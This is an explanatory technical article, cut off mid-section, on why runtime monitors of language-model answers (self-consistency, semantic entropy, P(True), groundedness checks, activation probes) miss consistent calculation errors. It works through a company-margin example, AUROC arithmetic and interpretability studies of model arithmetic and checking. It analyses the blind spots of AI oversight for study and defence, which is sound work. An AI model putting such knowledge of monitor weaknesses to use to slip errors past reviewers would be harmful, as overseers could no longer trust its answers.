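# Why runtime monitors miss calculation errors in language model answers

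## What runtime monitors measure and what a calculation error is

A runtime monitor scores a language model's answers while people are using the system and flags the ones that look doubtful. Language models now answer questions about company filings, spreadsheets and scientific tables. Many of the answers are numbers the model has calculated rather than copied from the source, and a reader can seldom tell at a glance whether they are right. Most monitors look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output, but a model can make a calculation error without showing any.

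A hypothetical company has two segments. Segment A has revenue of 900 and profit of 90, a margin of 10%. Segment B has revenue of 100 and profit of 40, a margin of 40%. The company's margin is total profit over total revenue, 130/1000, or 13%. An analyst asks a language model for the company's margin, and the model works out the two segment margins, averages them and reports 25%. The figures from the accounts, both segment margins and the arithmetic of the average are all correct. The mistake is using a plain average, which gives segment B half the weight although it brings in a tenth of the revenue. Weighting the margins by revenue gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%. The reported margin is nearly twice the true one, and nothing in the answer's wording shows the error.

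### Scoring an answer without an answer key

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses "monitoring" for any measurement of an AI system after it goes into operation. Checking answers belongs to the category the report calls functionality, which covers whether the system continues to work as intended. A runtime monitor is a narrow kind of monitoring. In its basic form, described in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on robots, a function turns the record of what the system has done so far into one number, and an alarm goes off when the number crosses a threshold. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use the same form for language models with the direction reversed. Each answer gets a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags the answer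 if its score falls below the threshold.

A runtime monitor has no correct answer to compare with the model's answer. Before release, a developer can run the model on questions with known answers and count the mistakes. In use, the correct answer isn't available. The analyst asked for the company margin because it wasn't already on file. Bouchard and Chauhan likewise write that comparison with known answers typically happens before deployment, while a live system can compare the answer with its source text or estimate how uncertain the model is.

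### The signals

**Token log-probability.** A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer has $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$, the two usual scores are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_t \log p_t.$$

The mean log-probability and the minimum token probability can give very different results. Suppose a worked solution has 200 tokens, 199 with probability 0.99 and one with 0.30. The mean, converted back into a probability, is 0.984, which barely reflects the weak token, while the minimum is 0.30. Dividing by length keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that dividing by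 length has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

The score also depends on which tokens it includes. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), a study of financial questions, takes the mean over the whole generated text, and both the mean and the minimum over the final answer alone. In the margin case the final answer is "25%", so the last two measures leave out the line where the model chose to average the two rates.

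**P(True).** This signal comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first answers the question. A new prompt then repeats the question, gives the proposed answer and offers two options, true and false. The score is the probability on "true" relative to the two together:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}}.$$

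Some versions give the model more context. Kadavath and colleagues also show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. Farquhar and colleagues include as many as 20 example questions with the verdicts filled in, so someone has to grade those examples first.

**Stated confidence** is a number the model writes to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides a response into the reasoning, then the answer, then a confidence value between 0 and 1. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, asks for the answer and a percentage in a single reply. Because stated confidence is text, it works with any model that can follow the instruction, whereas P(True) requires token probabilities. Bouchard and Chauhan use a coarser version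 in which a judge, either the same model or another one, labels the answer correct (scored 1), incorrect (0) or not sure (0.5).

**Self-consistency.** The system asks the same question again $k$ times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many of the new answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ match the answer $a_0$ that the user received:

$$c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}(a_i = a_0).$$

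Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to improve answers rather than monitor them. They sampled up to 40 solutions per question and took a majority vote over the final answers. They also suggested that the share of agreeing samples could serve as an estimate of uncertainty, which is how a monitor uses it.

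Suppose the user received 25%, and eight resamples give 13% five times and 25% three times. Self-consistency is then 3/8. Voss instead measures agreement with the most common answer, which here would be 5/8. The two measures differ whenever the system gave the user a minority answer, so it helps to check which one a study used. If all eight resamples return 25%, self-consistency is 1 and the mistake is a unanimous error, meaning a wrong answer that every resample repeats.

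Voss also tests a variant that changes the input's format. The model gets the same table in Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, with randomness turned off, and the score is the share of the four answers that agree.

**Semantic entropy.** Counting matches works for short answers. For sentences it breaks down, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings and mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sort the sampled answers into clusters by meaning, putting two answers together when each one implies the other, and compute the entropy over clusters:

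$$SE = -\sum_{C} P(C)\log P(C).$$

In the full version, $P(C)$ comes from the token probabilities of the answers in the cluster, and in the discrete version it is the cluster's share of the samples. If five of eight answers are 13% and three are 25%, the discrete value is 0.66 (using natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all eight agreed and 2.08 if all eight differed. Voss divides by the largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1, which turns 0.66 into a confidence of 0.68. For table answers, Voss also drops the implication test and clusters by exact match after tidying the format. Farquhar and colleagues built the measure for arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and exclude systematic failures of reasoning from its scope.

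A **groundedness check** compares the answer with the source, without using the model's uncertainty. *FactCG* (2025) defines a claim as grounded in a document if an ordinary reader would agree that the claim is true according to the document. A classifier scores each pair of document and claim, and a threshold turns the score into "supported" or "unsupported". *MiniCheck* (2024) accepts a sentence if at least one document supports it, on the assumption that a single document is enough to settle each claim.

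In the margin case, the claim "segment A earned 90 on revenue of 900" passes the check easily. The company margin is harder to check because neither 25% nor 13% appears in the accounts. The checker would have to do the division itself to determine which is correct.

**Activation probe.** While a model processes text it carries a long vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. A probe is a small classifier on those vectors. Wang takes the vectors at two-thirds of the model's depth, averages them over the tokens of the generated answer to get $\bar h$, and fits a logistic regression:

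$$m = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights $w$ and $b$ come from answers already graded as right or wrong. So the probe does need an answer key, though only in training. On the larger of the two question sets in the study, each model contributed about 6,100 graded answers, and Wang kept all questions about one filing together so that no probe faced a filing from its own training data. A second version reads the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists. It scores the question and its context.

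A probe on the answering model works only if the operator runs that model and can read its activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes an alternative in which a separate open model, the observer, processes the finished response and the probe reads the observer's activations.

Prices and access differ a good deal between these signals, and in practice they often decide which one a system can use.

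| Signal | Extra work per answer | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | One more pass over question, context and answer | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens | Text only |
| Self-consistency | $k$ further answers, often five to ten | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | The same samples, plus clustering | Text only (discrete version) or token probabilities |
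| Groundedness check | One classifier run per claim and document | The answer and the source text |
| Activation probe | One inner product | Internal activations and graded training answers |

Bouchard and Chauhan noted in 2025 that many commercial interfaces did not give out token probabilities, so customers of those interfaces cannot use the signal that takes the least compute. The number of groundedness checks grows faster than the table suggests. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so with five documents per fact, one biography needs 130 to 205 checks. Nearly all of the compute for an observer probe goes to running the observer, because the inner product is trivial.

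### Kinds of wrong number

A calculation error is a wrong value produced from the right inputs by a wrong operation or an arithmetic slip. An aggregation error is a calculation error in an operation over many entries, such as a sum, count or average; Voss gives the example of confusing a sum with a count. The 25% margin is an aggregation error over only two entries, but the same mistake can occur over forty subsidiaries. A selection error occurs earlier, when the wrong input is chosen, such as a figure from another year or another line of the accounts. Sign and scale errors have the right digits but the wrong sign or the wrong power of ten.

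| Error | What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation (slip) | Adds 90 and 40 to get 120, then divides by 1000 | 12% |
| Aggregation | Averages 10% and 40% without weights | 25% |
| Selection | Uses segment B's profit from the year before, 20 | 11% |
| Sign | Asked for the change from last year's 15%, reports a rise | +2 points, not −2 |
| Scale | Misplaces the decimal point | 1.3% |

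Sorting thousands of real mistakes this way requires a mechanical rule. Wang uses the program of operations that accompanies each question in one of the financial sets. If any operand (input value) of that program is missing from the model's written reasoning, the mistake counts as a selection error. If every operand is there, the mistake counts as a calculation error, which Wang calls a computation error.

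The rule is sensible, but it classifies some errors oddly. If the accounts had printed the two segment margins, and the model had averaged them directly without writing 90, 900, 40 or 100, the rule would classify the 25% as a selection error. It would also classify a skipped row in a long sum as a selection error if the model never wrote the row down, although most people would call that an addition error. Any split between the two types based on this rule is therefore approximate and probably undercounts aggregation errors.

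Wang's grader marks an answer wrong if it differs from the correct value by more than 2%, so for a true margin of 13%, 13.2% passes and 13.3% fails. The grader makes an exception for answers that are off by a factor of exactly 100 or 1,000 in either direction, because one model writes 13% where another writes 0.13, and filings switch between thousands and millions. It rejects answers that are off by a factor of ten or have the wrong sign. The exception means that a real thousandfold mistake can pass. Answers accepted only because of this unit rule make up 0.9 to 1.4% of the answers in one financial set and 2.9 to 5.1% in the other. Wang estimates that 4 to 6% of answers overall are mislabeled.

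### How to grade a monitor

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets three wrong. A monitor ranks all ten answers from most to least suspicious and places the wrong ones first, fourth and eighth.

The usual summary of such a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and seven right answers make 21 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer in first place ranks above all seven right ones, the one in fourth place above five, and the one in eighth place above two. The wrong answer therefore ranks higher in 14 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Ties count as half, so a signal that gives every answer the same score gets exactly 0.5.

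Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags. Both can change with the number of answers it flags. Suppose three answers are wrong. If people check the two answers the monitor ranks highest and find one mistake, precision is 50% and recall is 33%. If they check the top four and find two mistakes, precision is still 50%, but recall rises to 67%.

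With a review budget, an organization decides that its staff can check a fixed share of answers, say 20%, and uses the monitor's ranking to choose which ones. The baseline for comparison is random choice, which at a 20% budget catches 20% of the mistakes on average. The budget also limits how many mistakes can be caught. With two reviews and three mistakes, even a perfect ranking catches only two. The alternative is a fixed threshold, where a person reviews every answer below a certain confidence and the workload varies with the questions. Bouchard and Chauhan leave the choice of threshold to the operator, who has to weigh missed errors against needless reviews.

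AUROC doesn't reflect how rare mistakes are. If each right answer in the example is replaced with ten copies, there are 70 right answers and still three wrong ones, and AUROC stays at 0.67. But catching two mistakes now takes 22 reviews instead of four, and precision drops from 50% to 9%. When a model is usually right, reviewers can spend most of their time on correct answers even if the monitor has a respectable AUROC.

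Some studies report accuracy on the answers that remain after the system withholds the most suspicious ones. Farquhar and colleagues call this rejection accuracy. In the example, withholding the two most suspicious answers leaves six right answers out of eight, which raises accuracy from 70% to 75%.

A monitor's confidence scores can be calibrated without ranking answers well, and the ranking is what matters for deciding which answers to review. Scores are calibrated if, for example, answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The common measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A monitor that gave all ten answers a confidence of 70% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the three mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* makes this point with the same construction.

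### The question sets

Researchers need questions with known answers to grade a monitor. Wang describes FinQA as a set of questions that financial analysts wrote about excerpts from S&P 500 companies' filings from 1999 to 2019. The model has to find the right values in the excerpt and calculate a result from them, sometimes in several steps. TAT-QA has shorter questions about annual-report tables and the text around them, and more of its answers can be read directly from the page. FinanceBench contains questions about public companies that must be answered with evidence from their filings.

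WikiTableQuestions covers about 2,100 Wikipedia tables, with questions that combine several operations such as looking up, comparing and counting. Voss pairs it with TableBench, a much harder set that covers numerical reasoning, fact checking and data analysis. TabFact tests whether a model can decide if a Wikipedia table supports or refutes a written statement. SciTab does the same with claims and tables from scientific papers, and adds a third verdict for claims that the table neither supports nor refutes.

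SciQ contains multiple-choice science exam questions, most of which test knowledge more than calculation. ASyMOB tests symbolic mathematics, such as integrals, limits and differential equations. It also includes versions of its problems with different symbols or numbers, to test whether a model can still solve them.

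## Why agreement and probability do not establish a correct result

Suppose the model in the margin example averages the two segment margins every time, so the user's answer and all eight resamples give the same wrong margin, 25%. Self-consistency is 8/8 and semantic entropy is 0, the most reassuring values these signals can take. Both signals would have the same values if 25% were correct.

### Two companies with the same score

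A confidence signal is computed from the question and the model's outputs, without the correct answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) states in its definition of the problem that a method must build its score from the model's answer and other observable material, such as resampled responses or a stated confidence.

Suppose a second company has a segment A with revenue of 500 and profit of 50, and a segment B with revenue of 500 and profit of 200. The segment margins are again 10% and 40%. Because the segments are equally large, the plain average gives the correct company margin of 250/1000, or 25%. A model that always averages reports 25% for both companies, with the same working and the same agreement. No threshold on agreement or entropy can therefore flag the wrong answer for the first company without also flagging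 the right answer for the second.

Token probabilities have the same problem. Once the model has written "(10% + 40%) / 2", the next number is almost certain to be 25%, which is the correct result of that calculation. The model's mistake was choosing a plain average earlier. If it makes that choice every time, the tokens that express it also have high probability. P(True) has the model re-evaluate its answer under a different prompt, which helps if the model now weights by revenue but not if it takes a plain average again.

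*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a paper on models that list the objects in an image, proves a general limit on monitors that look only at outputs. If two situations produce the same distribution of outputs, any such monitor accepts the answer with the same probability in both, even if the answer is acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other. If the distributions differ, the acceptance probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With a distance of 0.1, a monitor that accepts the answer 95% of the time when it is acceptable also accepts it at least 85% of the time when it is unacceptable.

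Drawing more samples from a model only gives a more precise estimate of the same distribution of answers. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) polled models on five benchmarks with no outside verifier. Polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy over a single answer, even with 25 times the compute of ordinary sampling.

### Slips vary and fixed procedures don't

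Low agreement among resampled answers can still predict error if wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones across questions, as they do when the errors are random slips. For example, if a model adds incorrectly in one attempt out of ten, most resamples will disagree with a wrong answer.

A model can repeat the same wrong procedure across samples. If it averages the margins with probability $p$ on each attempt, all eight resamples repeat the 25% with probability $p^8$. That is 0.17 for $p = 0.8$, 0.66 for $p = 0.95$ and 0.92 for $p = 0.99$, so the more consistently the model makes the error, the less likely the resamples are to disagree and reveal it. A majority vote doesn't help either. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out that when a model is wrong on most samples, its error becomes the majority answer.

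*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared how self-consistent and varying errors change with model size. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors on science questions fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. The models date from 2024, and the study counts errors of fact along with any errors of calculation, but the pattern affects how to interpret a monitor's overall score.

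### How a respectable AUROC hides unanimous errors

AUROC compares random pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Let a share $w_v$ of the wrong answers be variable errors and a share $w_u$ be unanimous errors. A randomly drawn wrong answer is of the first kind with probability $w_v$ and of the second with probability $w_u$, and in both cases the comparison is with the same pool of right answers. So

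$$\text{AUROC} = w_v A_v + w_u A_u,$$

where $A_v$ and $A_u$ are the AUROCs for each kind of error taken alone.

For self-consistency, $A_u$ follows from the definition and cannot exceed 0.5. A unanimous error has an agreement of 1, the highest possible score. Each comparison with a right answer counts as 0.5 if the right answer is also unanimous, and as 0 if it has any disagreement, because its lower agreement ranks it as more suspicious than the error. If 80% of right answers are unanimous, $A_u = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$.

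Suppose 60% of the errors are variable and the monitor detects them with an AUROC of 0.90, while the other 40% are unanimous and it detects them with an AUROC of 0.40. The overall AUROC is $0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.40 = 0.70$. The monitor does worse than chance on the unanimous errors, even though many readers would consider an overall AUROC of 0.70 useful.

The same numbers look like this for 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong:

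| | Samples vary | All samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 180 | 720 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 |

Reviewing all 240 answers with some disagreement catches 60 mistakes, a precision of 25%. The other 760 answers all have the same score, and 40 of them are wrong. The monitor can't rank them, so reviewers would need about 19 random checks to find each further mistake. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that flags one of these 40 errors flags all 1,000 answers.

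A score of 0.90 also doesn't require any ability to distinguish variable errors from right answers that vary. Variable errors rank above all 720 unanimous right answers because they vary. Even if their order among the 180 other right answers is random, they score $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.90$.

The overall AUROC also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose a better model makes 20 variable errors instead of 60 but still makes the 40 unanimous ones. The AUROC drops from 0.70 to 0.57, even though the monitor detects each kind of error as well as before. Tan and colleagues measured the two kinds separately, and semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on variable ones.

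Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that overall AUROC is misleading because easy cases dominate it. They prefer to fix the false alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.1% of correct answers, and report how many errors the monitor still catches. They also argue that semantic entropy and P(True) are both forms of clustering that measure a model's internal consistency. Their data suggest that the two signals are less alike than this implies. On one set of science questions, the 10% of answers that each method ranked as most uncertain had an overlap of only 0.08 (shared answers divided by all answers that either method picked). This may just mean that both rankings are noisy. It may also mean that P(True) reacts to something that resampling misses, in which case a result about agreement doesn't fully apply to P(True).

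### Why groundedness checks miss derived numbers

A groundedness check works for numbers that the source text states. For a derived number, the source contains the operands but not the result.

An answering model might write "The company's margin was 25%" when the correct figure is 13%. If the accounts don't state the margin, a checker that requires the figure to appear in them rejects both 25% and 13%. A checker that requires only the numbers used to calculate the margin accepts both. To tell them apart, the checker has to do the calculation that the answering model got wrong, and a classifier that outputs one support score may get it wrong too.

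Splitting the answer into smaller claims doesn't solve this. Dividing profit by revenue in the accounts confirms that segment A had a margin of 10% and segment B a margin of 40%, and the average of 10% and 40% is 25%. The error is the assumption that a company's margin equals the plain average of its segments' margins. The answer may never state that assumption, and the accounts wouldn't normally include a statement that contradicts it. Chen and colleagues recommend checking small claims against search engines, databases and formal theorem provers. A search engine could confirm every figure in this answer, but only the prover could check the faulty step, and someone would first have to give it the right definition of the company's margin.

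The problem is worse when the operands are spread over several documents. A checker like *MiniCheck*, which accepts a claim if any single document supports it, could reject even the correct 13% when the two segments' figures come from different filings.

An operator must therefore choose between a strict check, which flags derived numbers whether they are right or wrong, and a lenient check, which misses the errors. On a question set like FinQA, where most answers need some calculation, the strict check would flag most answers.

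### When agreement should match accuracy

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the best theoretical case for agreement in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. For each question, they draw 50 responses, group them by final answer, and take the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the most common answer is right at a rate equal to its share. If every model were semantically calibrated, agreement would be a good monitor, because answers with a share near 100% would almost always be right.

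The theory explains why some models should be calibrated. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, trains on a loss that penalizes it for giving low probability to the text that follows. Suppose such a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from the most common answer whenever its confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then assume that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn, but they have only partial theoretical support for this assumption.

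The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it writes anything, how its own final answers will be distributed. It needs this estimate because it writes token by token, so it has to start shifting probability between final answers at the first token. It does not need to know which answer is right. A model can plausibly make this estimate when asked for the capital of France. In a calculation with several steps, the final number usually depends on working that the model hasn't written yet, so the condition no longer holds when the model reasons step by step.

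Reinforcement learning and preference tuning during post-training reward answers that score well, and nothing in that objective requires a model's probabilities to match its accuracy. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect these models to be calibrated, though it doesn't rule it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of their question sets covered mathematics, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems). The direction of the error depended on the model and the questions.

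| Model and style of answer | GSM8K | OpenMathInstruct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, immediate answer | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Base model, step by step | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model, step by step | Underconfident | Overconfident |

A model is underconfident when its most common answer is right more often than that answer's share suggests. On GSM8K, the most common answer from base models that reasoned step by step was nearly always right, but it led the others by a small margin. A monitor that flags low agreement would raise many false alarms there. A model is overconfident when the share overstates accuracy, which is dangerous because a monitor can then miss wrong answers. In these tests, models were overconfident on mathematics only when they were instruction-tuned and reasoning about hard problems, which is also the closest match to how people use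 models for difficult calculations.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can be consistently wrong on one type of question, because calibration is an average over a whole set of questions. If such a model has 95% confidence on each of 1,000 questions, it gets 50 of them wrong, and all 50 could be about weighted averages. The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions built around common misconceptions, and averaging percentages without weights is plausibly one of those.

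### Deciding whether two answers are the same

Semantic entropy also requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. This step can wrongly group answers with different meanings or separate answers with the same meaning.

Suppose all eight samples give the same wrong margin, five written as "25%" and three as "0.25". If the judge treats these as different answers, semantic entropy is 0.66, the same as when five samples give 13% and three give 25%. The monitor would flag this wrong answer only because the notation varies, and it would equally flag a right answer in mixed notation.

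False matches lower the score instead. If four samples give 12.4% and four give 12.9% because they used different formulas, the entropy should be 0.69. But if the judge treats the two figures as a match, the entropy is 0 and the score doesn't show the disagreement. This is most likely with nearby numbers, because rounding and some wrong formulas both produce small differences.

Using a fixed tolerance to group answers removes the need for a judge, but the result can depend on the order of the answers. Under a 2% tolerance, 13.0 matches 13.2 and 13.2 matches 13.4, but 13.0 doesn't match 13.4. If the system compares each new answer with the first member of each group, starting from 13.2 puts all three in one group and gives an entropy of 0, while starting from 13.0 leaves 13.4 in its own group and gives an entropy of 0.64.

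Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, study a judge whose chance of a false match depends on the pair, so close meanings can be easier to confuse than distant ones. They assume three possible meanings and exactly known error probabilities, so a statistician can correct for the errors. If the meanings were visible, the squared error of the entropy estimate would shrink at the rate $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers. With a weak judge, the best achievable rate over much of the range they study is $(n^4\Delta^6)^{-1/3}$, where the small number $\Delta$ sets how much the judge's verdicts depend on the meanings. For some judges, two answer distributions with different entropies produce the same average patterns of verdicts among up to four answers. No estimator can reliably tell these distributions apart unless there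 are enough answers to use patterns among five. These results concern very large samples and judges only slightly better than noise. They show that a judge's errors can make entropy harder to estimate even when the error rates are known, but they don't predict how far off an estimate would be with a decent judge and eight samples.

For short numerical answers, the practical remedy is to avoid a judge model. On the mathematical questions, Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the final answers by pattern matching and compared the normalized strings. This makes the entropy more accurate, but it is still 0 when all the sampled answers give the same wrong result.

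### What confidence signals can still do

The argument shows that agreement can't certify an answer, though agreement may still carry information. When a question has one correct answer, disagreement proves that there is an error, even without an answer key. If the samples contain both 13% and 25%, for example, at least one is wrong. *From Seeing to Reporting* extends this to lists of objects by using the mismatch between two lists as a lower bound on their combined error. The bound doesn't identify which list is wrong, and it is zero when two wrong lists are identical.

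Consistency between answers still helps find errors, even though many wrong answers are consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions from each of four sets of financial questions. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or adding irrelevant text, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Of all wrong answers, 60% scored at least 0.8. However, 34% of answers scoring below 0.8 were wrong, compared with 6% of the rest, so their odds of being wrong were about eight times as high. Reviewing only the answers below 0.8, about a tenth of the total, would have caught 40% of the errors, nearly four times as many as reviewing the same number at random.

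On FinQA, the set that requires calculation from tables, 83% of errors (271 of 327) were highly consistent, compared with 56% on the three multiple-choice sets together. This fits the argument, but the 327 errors come from repeated variations of only 200 questions, so a few questions that repeatedly produced the same error could account for much of the difference. Some of the errors may also be correct answers, because a consistent correct answer is counted as a consistent error when the answer key is wrong. Wang estimated that 4 to 6% of answers were mislabeled in another grading of financial questions, which is not small compared with FinQA's error rate here of about 9%.

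Asking other models adds information as long as they make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model repeated an error. The errors of the newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested overlapped more. On 4,264 common items, both models were consistently wrong on 159, while independent failures would have produced about 45 shared errors of any kind.

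Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that when models share weaknesses, adding more votes cannot reduce the error rate below a certain level. Suppose every model takes a plain average of the segment margins, ignoring revenues, and this gives the right answer to 30% of such questions. The best rule for accepting or rejecting their answers is then to reject them all, which is still wrong 30% of the time because it rejects the correct answers too.

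Several formal results show how external labels would help a detector find errors. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that sees an endless list of true statements and must eventually decide whether a model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is possible only if the detector could also identify, from the list alone, which of many candidate sets of truths the list comes from, and for most collections of candidates it can't. If the detector also receives false statements labeled as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The setting has no prompts or limits on computing, and the detector may take arbitrarily long to succeed.

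*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) similarly concludes that estimating how often a predictor is wrong requires a minimum number of labeled examples, no matter how many unlabeled ones are available.

To get labels, an operator has to check some answers that the monitor did not flag. In the system that Chang and Zhang analyze, a human expert judges only the items that cheaper agents select. Those judgments show how many of the selected items were good, but they put only a loose limit on how many good items the agents missed. Judging a random sample of the rest can provide an estimate of that number without assumptions about the agents. In the example with 1,000 answers, checking a random 190 of the 760 unanimous ones would turn up ten mistakes on average, enough to show that unanimous answers can't be assumed correct.

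These theorems are less discouraging for calculation than for facts, because they assume that the detector can't work out the truth itself. In the margin example, a program can do so by dividing each company's total profit by its total revenue. The two companies receive the same confidence score but have different accounts, so the program gets 13% for one and 25% for the other without an answer key. This program recalculates the margin instead of measuring confidence, and its verdict depends on whether it uses the right formula and inputs.

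Activation probes are trained on graded answers, and the model's activations may differ between the two companies even when its outputs are identical. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on questions built around popular misconceptions, where the models confidently favored the wrong answer. Probes scored 0.80 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.64 for output-based signals. On standard questions, P(True) did about as well as a classifier on the activations. All the questions tested facts or common sense, and the models read prepared answers, so the results don't show whether activations reveal a wrong formula in a model's own calculation.

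## How models compute and check arithmetic internally

A small language model can add 5 and 8 correctly and still approve a solution that contains 5 + 8 = 16. Researchers study such failures in open models, where they can read and change the activations. Most of these experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and sums much simpler than those in a company's accounts.

The models pass each token through a stack of layers, about 26 to 32 in the small models here. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and small networks called MLPs transform the result.

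### Shortcuts instead of long addition

According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), recent research suggests that language models do arithmetic using many neurons that each apply a rule of thumb, rather than a single algorithm. In an example from *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), one neuron may respond to results between 200 and 290, and another to results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Together these two rules leave 18 possible results, and further rules narrow the choice. The same study found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B, so a mistake could affect one digit and leave the others right.

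Shortcuts can also make wrong products look plausible. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two models to multiply numbers of three to five digits without showing any working. The models got the first and last digits right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10% on the longer problems. In 47 × 56 = 2,632, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6 and the first mostly on 4 × 5, while the middle digits depend on several products and carries. A wrong product can therefore have the right size and the right last digit, which is what a person checks at a glance.

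In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it. Carrying mistakes would then occur when internal noise pushes the quantity over the rounding threshold. These mistakes would be random, unlike the choice of a plain average in the margin example.

### Checking by comparison

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tests how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters check short solutions to addition problems. Every problem adds two single-digit numbers with a two-digit sum. In one, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the solution adds the numbers and states how many apples she has. In solutions with an error, the wrong number appears in the calculation, the conclusion or both. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model completes it with a word such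 as "valid" or "invalid".

| Calculation | Conclusion | Qwen-2.5 | Qwen-2.5-Math | Llama-3.2 | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 13 apples | 61% | 99% | 88% | 90% |
| 5 + 8 = 13 | 16 apples | 59% | 99% | 86% | 89% |
| 5 + 8 = 16 | 16 apples | 12% | 3% | 12% | 41% |

Each percentage is the share of solution pairs in which a model rejected the wrong solution and accepted the matching correct one, so always answering "valid" scores 0% and choosing at random scores 25%. Three of the four models did worse than random choice when the same wrong number appeared twice. The model tuned for mathematics was the best at finding a mismatch and the worst at finding a repeated error, at 3.4%. Yet all four models gave the right sum every time when they had to complete the equation themselves.

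To find the parts of a model that produce the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching. This is a fast approximation of activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a solution with an error that it rejects, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the matching correct solution, which it accepts.
3. Run the correct solution again, replacing one activation with the saved one.

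If the third run moves the verdict toward "invalid", the replaced activation helps detect errors. The smallest models have 84,715 connections (edges) between components at each token position, so testing them one by one would take too long. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients:

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{error}} - z_{\text{correct}})\cdot\frac{\partial P}{\partial z}.$$

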